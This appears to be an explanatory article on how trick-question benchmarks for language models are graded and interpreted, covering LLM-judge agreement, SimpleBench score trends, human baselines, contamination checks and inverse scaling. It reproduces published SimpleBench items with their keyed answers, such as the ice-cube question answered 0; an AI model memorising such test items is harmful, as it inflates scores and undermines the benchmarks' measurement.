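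A better check would randomly sample both accepted and rejected answers from every model. Two people would grade them independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, and then settle any disagreements. The testers could then report how often the judge rejected right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones.

Overall agreement with people can hide a useless judge. If 97% of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people 97% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

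kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 97%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

A judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 LLM judges and found kappas of 0.616 to 0.898 on one benchmark but 0.376 to 0.511 on another. Testers therefore need to check a judge on their own questions, with the prompt they plan to use. The prompt matters because describing the constraint in it made the CORE-100 judge reject right answers.

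Small grading errors matter more when a model has to be right every time. If a judge wrongly rejected 0.3% of right answers at random, a perfect model's ordinary score would be 99.7%, but its score for families of 16 runs, all of which must be right, would be about 95%.

Judges can also favour some models, and grading more answers won't fix that. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrected for GPT-4's known biases in judging chatbot responses. The correction reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of models, though the data were the same. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), each of the three models tested ranked itself first.

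This kind of bias has less effect when a judge only compares a short answer with a key. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT models took the top two places under a Gemini judge, but the judge could still have favoured Gemini slightly. A second judge from another company would help, as long as people also review some of the answers on which the two judges agree, to catch shared mistakes.

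## What rising scores show

SimpleBench avoids LLM judges by giving every question six options, one of them correct. Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, started it in 2024. Its 213 questions cover space and time, social intelligence and trick wording, and need only high-school knowledge, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Each model's score is its average accuracy over five attempts at every question, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. The team keeps most of the questions private.

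One published question, on SimpleBench's *Try Yourself* page, is about Beth, who puts ice cubes in a frying pan: four whole ones as the first minute begins, five a minute later, some more a minute after that and none in the fourth minute. While the pan was frying an egg, she added an average of five cubes a minute. The task is to find how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The question looks like an exercise in averages:

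(4 + 5 + x + 0) / 4 = 5, so x = 11

That makes 20 cubes in all. The options in *competition_dataset*, a file of 20 SimpleBench questions with answers, are 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5. The answer marked correct is 0, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg melts ice.

This answer key relies on the word "whole". The last 11 cubes have had only a minute to melt, so some ice would probably be left, but no cube would be intact. Zero also stands out among the options, so a model could choose it because the question looks like a trick, without accounting for the heat. If Beth put the same cubes in a bowl in a freezer, the answer would be 20, and a model that had only learned to reject the calculated answer would get it wrong.

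Another published question alters the riddle about a liar and a truth-teller so that both sisters lie. Asking either one which path leads to the treasure is enough, because the treasure must be on the other path. This works only if there are exactly two paths. The *Try Yourself* version mentions two, but the version in *competition_dataset* doesn't give a number, so its answer key is open to objection.

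### From 42% to 87% in two years

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 17.8% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | Nine people | 83.7% |

The scores up to late 2025 come from SimpleBench's own leaderboard. Doroshenko (2026) recorded in *AI Benchmark Digest* on 11 June that Claude Fable had taken first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 79.6%. The September score comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by Tabbit, which makes an AI browser. Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard, made on 8 September, lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

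SimpleBench's introduction confirms the 81.9% but lists Claude Fable as the top model and puts people ahead of every model tested. This doesn't count against the September score, because the team has been slow to update that paragraph before. In late 2025 it still mentioned 13 models and o1-preview's 41.7%, while the leaderboard below it listed 51 models and had Gemini 3 Pro in first place. Tabbit's copy also matches the site on Claude Fable 5 and the human score.

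The rise from 41.7% to 86.6% means about 96 more questions answered correctly, far too many to be due to chance. But small differences between top scores mean little. The 0.1-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro is about one answer out of 1,065.

GPT-4o mini had the lowest score, 10.7%, which is below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. A model that simply couldn't work out the answers should do about as well as guessing, so the wrong options probably misled this one, as the question writers intended.

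### The human score

According to Tabbit, the nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly selected questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question, so the results can't show which questions people find hard or which keys they would dispute. (No whole number of right answers out of 225 rounds to 83.7%, so some of the nine may have answered more or fewer than 25.)

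If the 225 answers are independent, the standard error is

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 2.5 points,

and the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 89%. The true margin is probably wider, because some people are better at such questions than others and nine people are a small sample of them. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the interval would be about 76% to 91%.

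Claude Fable 5.1's score of 86.6% and Claude Fable 5's 81.9% both fall inside even the narrower interval, so the data don't establish that people were ahead in June or that a model had overtaken them by September. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point either way would take about 5,200 answers, or about 210 people answering 25 questions each.

In 2024, Philip wrote on an early SimpleBench page that English-speaking people, including smart high-school students, "can score 90%+". This figure and the human average could both be right, since a careful person may well beat the average. But whether models have caught up depends on which figure is used, because no model on the September leaderboard had reached 90%.

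### Four explanations for a rise

Scores might rise because models reason better, but there are other possible explanations. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, developers may have trained models on similar tricks, or models may have learned to treat any question that looks too easy as a trick. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results on questions the model hasn't seen.

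| Cause of the rise | New questions with a familiar trick | New kinds of trick | Lookalikes without a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Higher scores | Higher scores | Equal or higher scores |
| Leaked questions | No change | No change | No change or lower scores |
| Training on similar tricks | Higher scores | Little change | No change or lower scores |
| Learned suspicion | Higher scores | Higher scores | Lower scores |

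The freezer version of the ice-cube question is a lookalike without a trick. If the original question leaked, scores on the freezer version could fall, because a model that had memorised "0" might repeat that answer. Several causes can also act at once, so real results will seldom match a single row.

SimpleBench's leaderboard provides some evidence that reasoning helps, but writing out steps was clearly not enough by itself. DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.9%, compared with 18.9% for V3, the model DeepSeek developed it from. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 1.5 points from its reasoning mode, perhaps partly because the standard prompt already tells models to think step by step, so they write out some reasoning even with that mode off. The small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored only 18.1% and 22.8%, while the full-sized o3 scored 53.1%.

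Progress was also uneven. GPT-4o scored 7 points lower than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The SimpleBench team suggests this may be because OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for mathematics and coding. If they are right, a model can improve at those subjects while getting worse at everyday questions.

The team also tested some models with a prompt written specifically for the benchmark, and it improved scores only slightly. If that prompt warned of tricks, the result would suggest that a warning alone did little to help the models of that time. The result doesn't show what newer models have learned in training.

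### How much leaks could explain

A *private holdout* is a set of questions that the testers never publish. As long as it stays private, it rules out leaks as the cause of rising scores, but not other explanations, since a model can still be trained on similar tricks from elsewhere.

Philip originally described SimpleBench's questions as "fully private". The team has since released at least 20 of them, and *Simple Bench Public*, a copy on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, has the questions and answers together. If all 20 count toward the score, a model that went from getting none of them right to getting all of them right would gain

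20 / 213 ≈ 9 points.

This is far less than the 45-point rise, so leaks can explain most of the rise only if many of the private questions leaked too. That is possible, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, though the testers don't have to send the answers. A rise on BrainBench would be harder to interpret, because Tang made the whole dataset public.

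Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions is a simple check for leaks, but it needs enough public questions. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error on 20 questions is about 9 points, so even a score 15 points higher on the public questions could be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues released about 20% of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam, or roughly 109, which would reduce the standard error to about 4 points. The two sets should also be equally hard, which is easier to ensure if the testers choose the public questions at random.

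Newly written questions are another control. A model can't have memorised a question that someone wrote after its training ended. *LiveBench*, a general benchmark, uses this approach and updates its questions frequently. But new questions may be harder than the old ones, and a lower score on them could then look like evidence of leaks. An older model, trained before either set existed, can help to separate the two:

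leak estimate = (new model's score on old questions − its score on new questions) − (old model's score on old questions − its score on new questions)

Suppose a new model scores 87% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, while an old model scores 42% and 38%. The old model's 4-point drop reflects the new questions' extra difficulty, so about 5 points of the new model's 9-point drop might come from leaks. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not hold if one model is much stronger.

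Testers can also generate variants by changing a question's names, numbers or layout, as Kelly and colleagues did for their families of four. A model that has memorised the exact answer to one version should do worse on the others. But if the trick stays the same, doing well on every variant doesn't rule out that the model was trained on that kind of trick.

### Looking for leaks from the outside

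Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often have to infer contamination from a model's answers. Epoch AI, for instance, can only say that it suspects contamination in Qwen3-Max-Instruct's results on the factual test it describes in *SimpleQA Verified*.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tries three ways of detecting leaks from MMLU, the popular knowledge test on which MMLU-Pro is based. The six models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, but the methods are still relevant to trick questions.

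They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met this test. A flag shows that a question is online, but not that a model learned it. They estimate that leaks raised overall accuracy by 4 points, but they calculated this by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4. The estimate would therefore be above zero even if the models had learned nothing from the leaks.

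Next, they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other also described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. A model must first work out what an indirect description refers to, so it could do worse on those questions without having memorised the originals. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the reworded questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected or marked its answers.

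In the third method, researchers hid one wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the hidden one. The models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time. In a separate test, they correctly filled in a word missing from the question 47.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorisation. They counted a question if the model passed either test, and matching half of the hidden option's wording was enough to pass.

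That conclusion is too strong. Filling in a missing word is close to what language models learn to do with any text, so they can beat random guessing even on questions they have never seen. Reproducing a wrong option exactly is better evidence of a leak, although some options are predictable, such as a missing number in a regular series. The right control is to run both tests on similar questions written after the models' training ended. If the models did equally well on those, the original results would reflect good guessing rather than leaks.

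Scores can also change because the testers changed the procedure. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction discouraging models from declining to answer to its SimpleQA Verified prompt. It chose the wording after testing nine versions on 12 models, and withdrew its earlier scores. Comparing scores over several years therefore requires checking that the prompt stayed the same.

### Practice and suspicion

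Training on similar tricks is harder to detect than leaks, because even a private or newly written test can't reveal it if the test's tricks are of a familiar kind. Some Chinese developers, for example, have used posts from the Ruozhiba forum as training data. There was also an early incentive to target SimpleBench. Within months of the benchmark's release, *A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench* (2024) proposed a method for raising scores on it.

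A gain that comes from practice can still be real. People who work through many brainteasers may learn to check what a question asks, and the habit could help them with everyday problems. How far the improvement extends matters more. If a model practised on questions about melting ice, testers could try a question about a candle that burns down, then one about a meeting that has already ended, which involves no physics. Improvement on all three is closer to what people mean by better reasoning, but a gain that disappears by the third question suggests that the model learned a set of tricks.

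A suspicious model that always avoids the obvious answer would do well on new kinds of trick question too. Only matched controls without a trick can rule out suspicion as the cause of rising scores. SimpleBench has no such controls, so its scores alone can't show how much of the rise is due to suspicion.

Results from other tests suggest that suspicion doesn't fully explain the higher scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 79.6% on SimpleBench, also did well on the altered riddles, and a model that suspected a trick everywhere would have failed most of them. On CORE-100, the best models usually changed their answers when the constraint was removed, though all of them showed some over-activation. Neither test included o1-preview, so the results apply to recent models and don't show how much of the improvement since 2024 came from better reasoning.

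### When larger models did worse

Scores on trick questions haven't always risen as models improved. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest begun in 2022, invited tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. One asks the model to give a famous quotation a different ending, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". A larger model is more likely to know the saying and wrongly answer "fonder". Another task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, which is then 4 instead of 3.

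McKenzie and colleagues identified four possible causes. A model may repeat a memorised sequence instead of following the instruction in the prompt, or copy an undesirable pattern from its training data. It may do an easier task that resembles the real one. It may also infer the wrong rule from the worked examples in the prompt, even when those examples are correct.

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested the same 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), trained with five times as much computation as those in the contest. They report that performance still declined steadily as models grew on only four tasks. On six others, it fell up to a certain size and then rose, and on the last one it improved with size. Giving the models a worked example or having them reason step by step helped further.

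They suggest that only large enough models can avoid the easier task. In the quotation example, a small model may not have learned the saying, so it wouldn't strongly favor "fonder". A medium-sized model has learned the saying but doesn't reliably follow the instruction, while a large one has learned the saying and can still follow the instruction. Testing only the small and medium-sized models would suggest that the problem gets worse with scale.

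These results are dated, because all the models tested predate the first reasoning models. The altered riddles from 2026 are the closest recent equivalent, because they also have a memorised ending that conflicts with the words in the prompt. Memorised answers seemed to interfere there too, though less for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for the other models.
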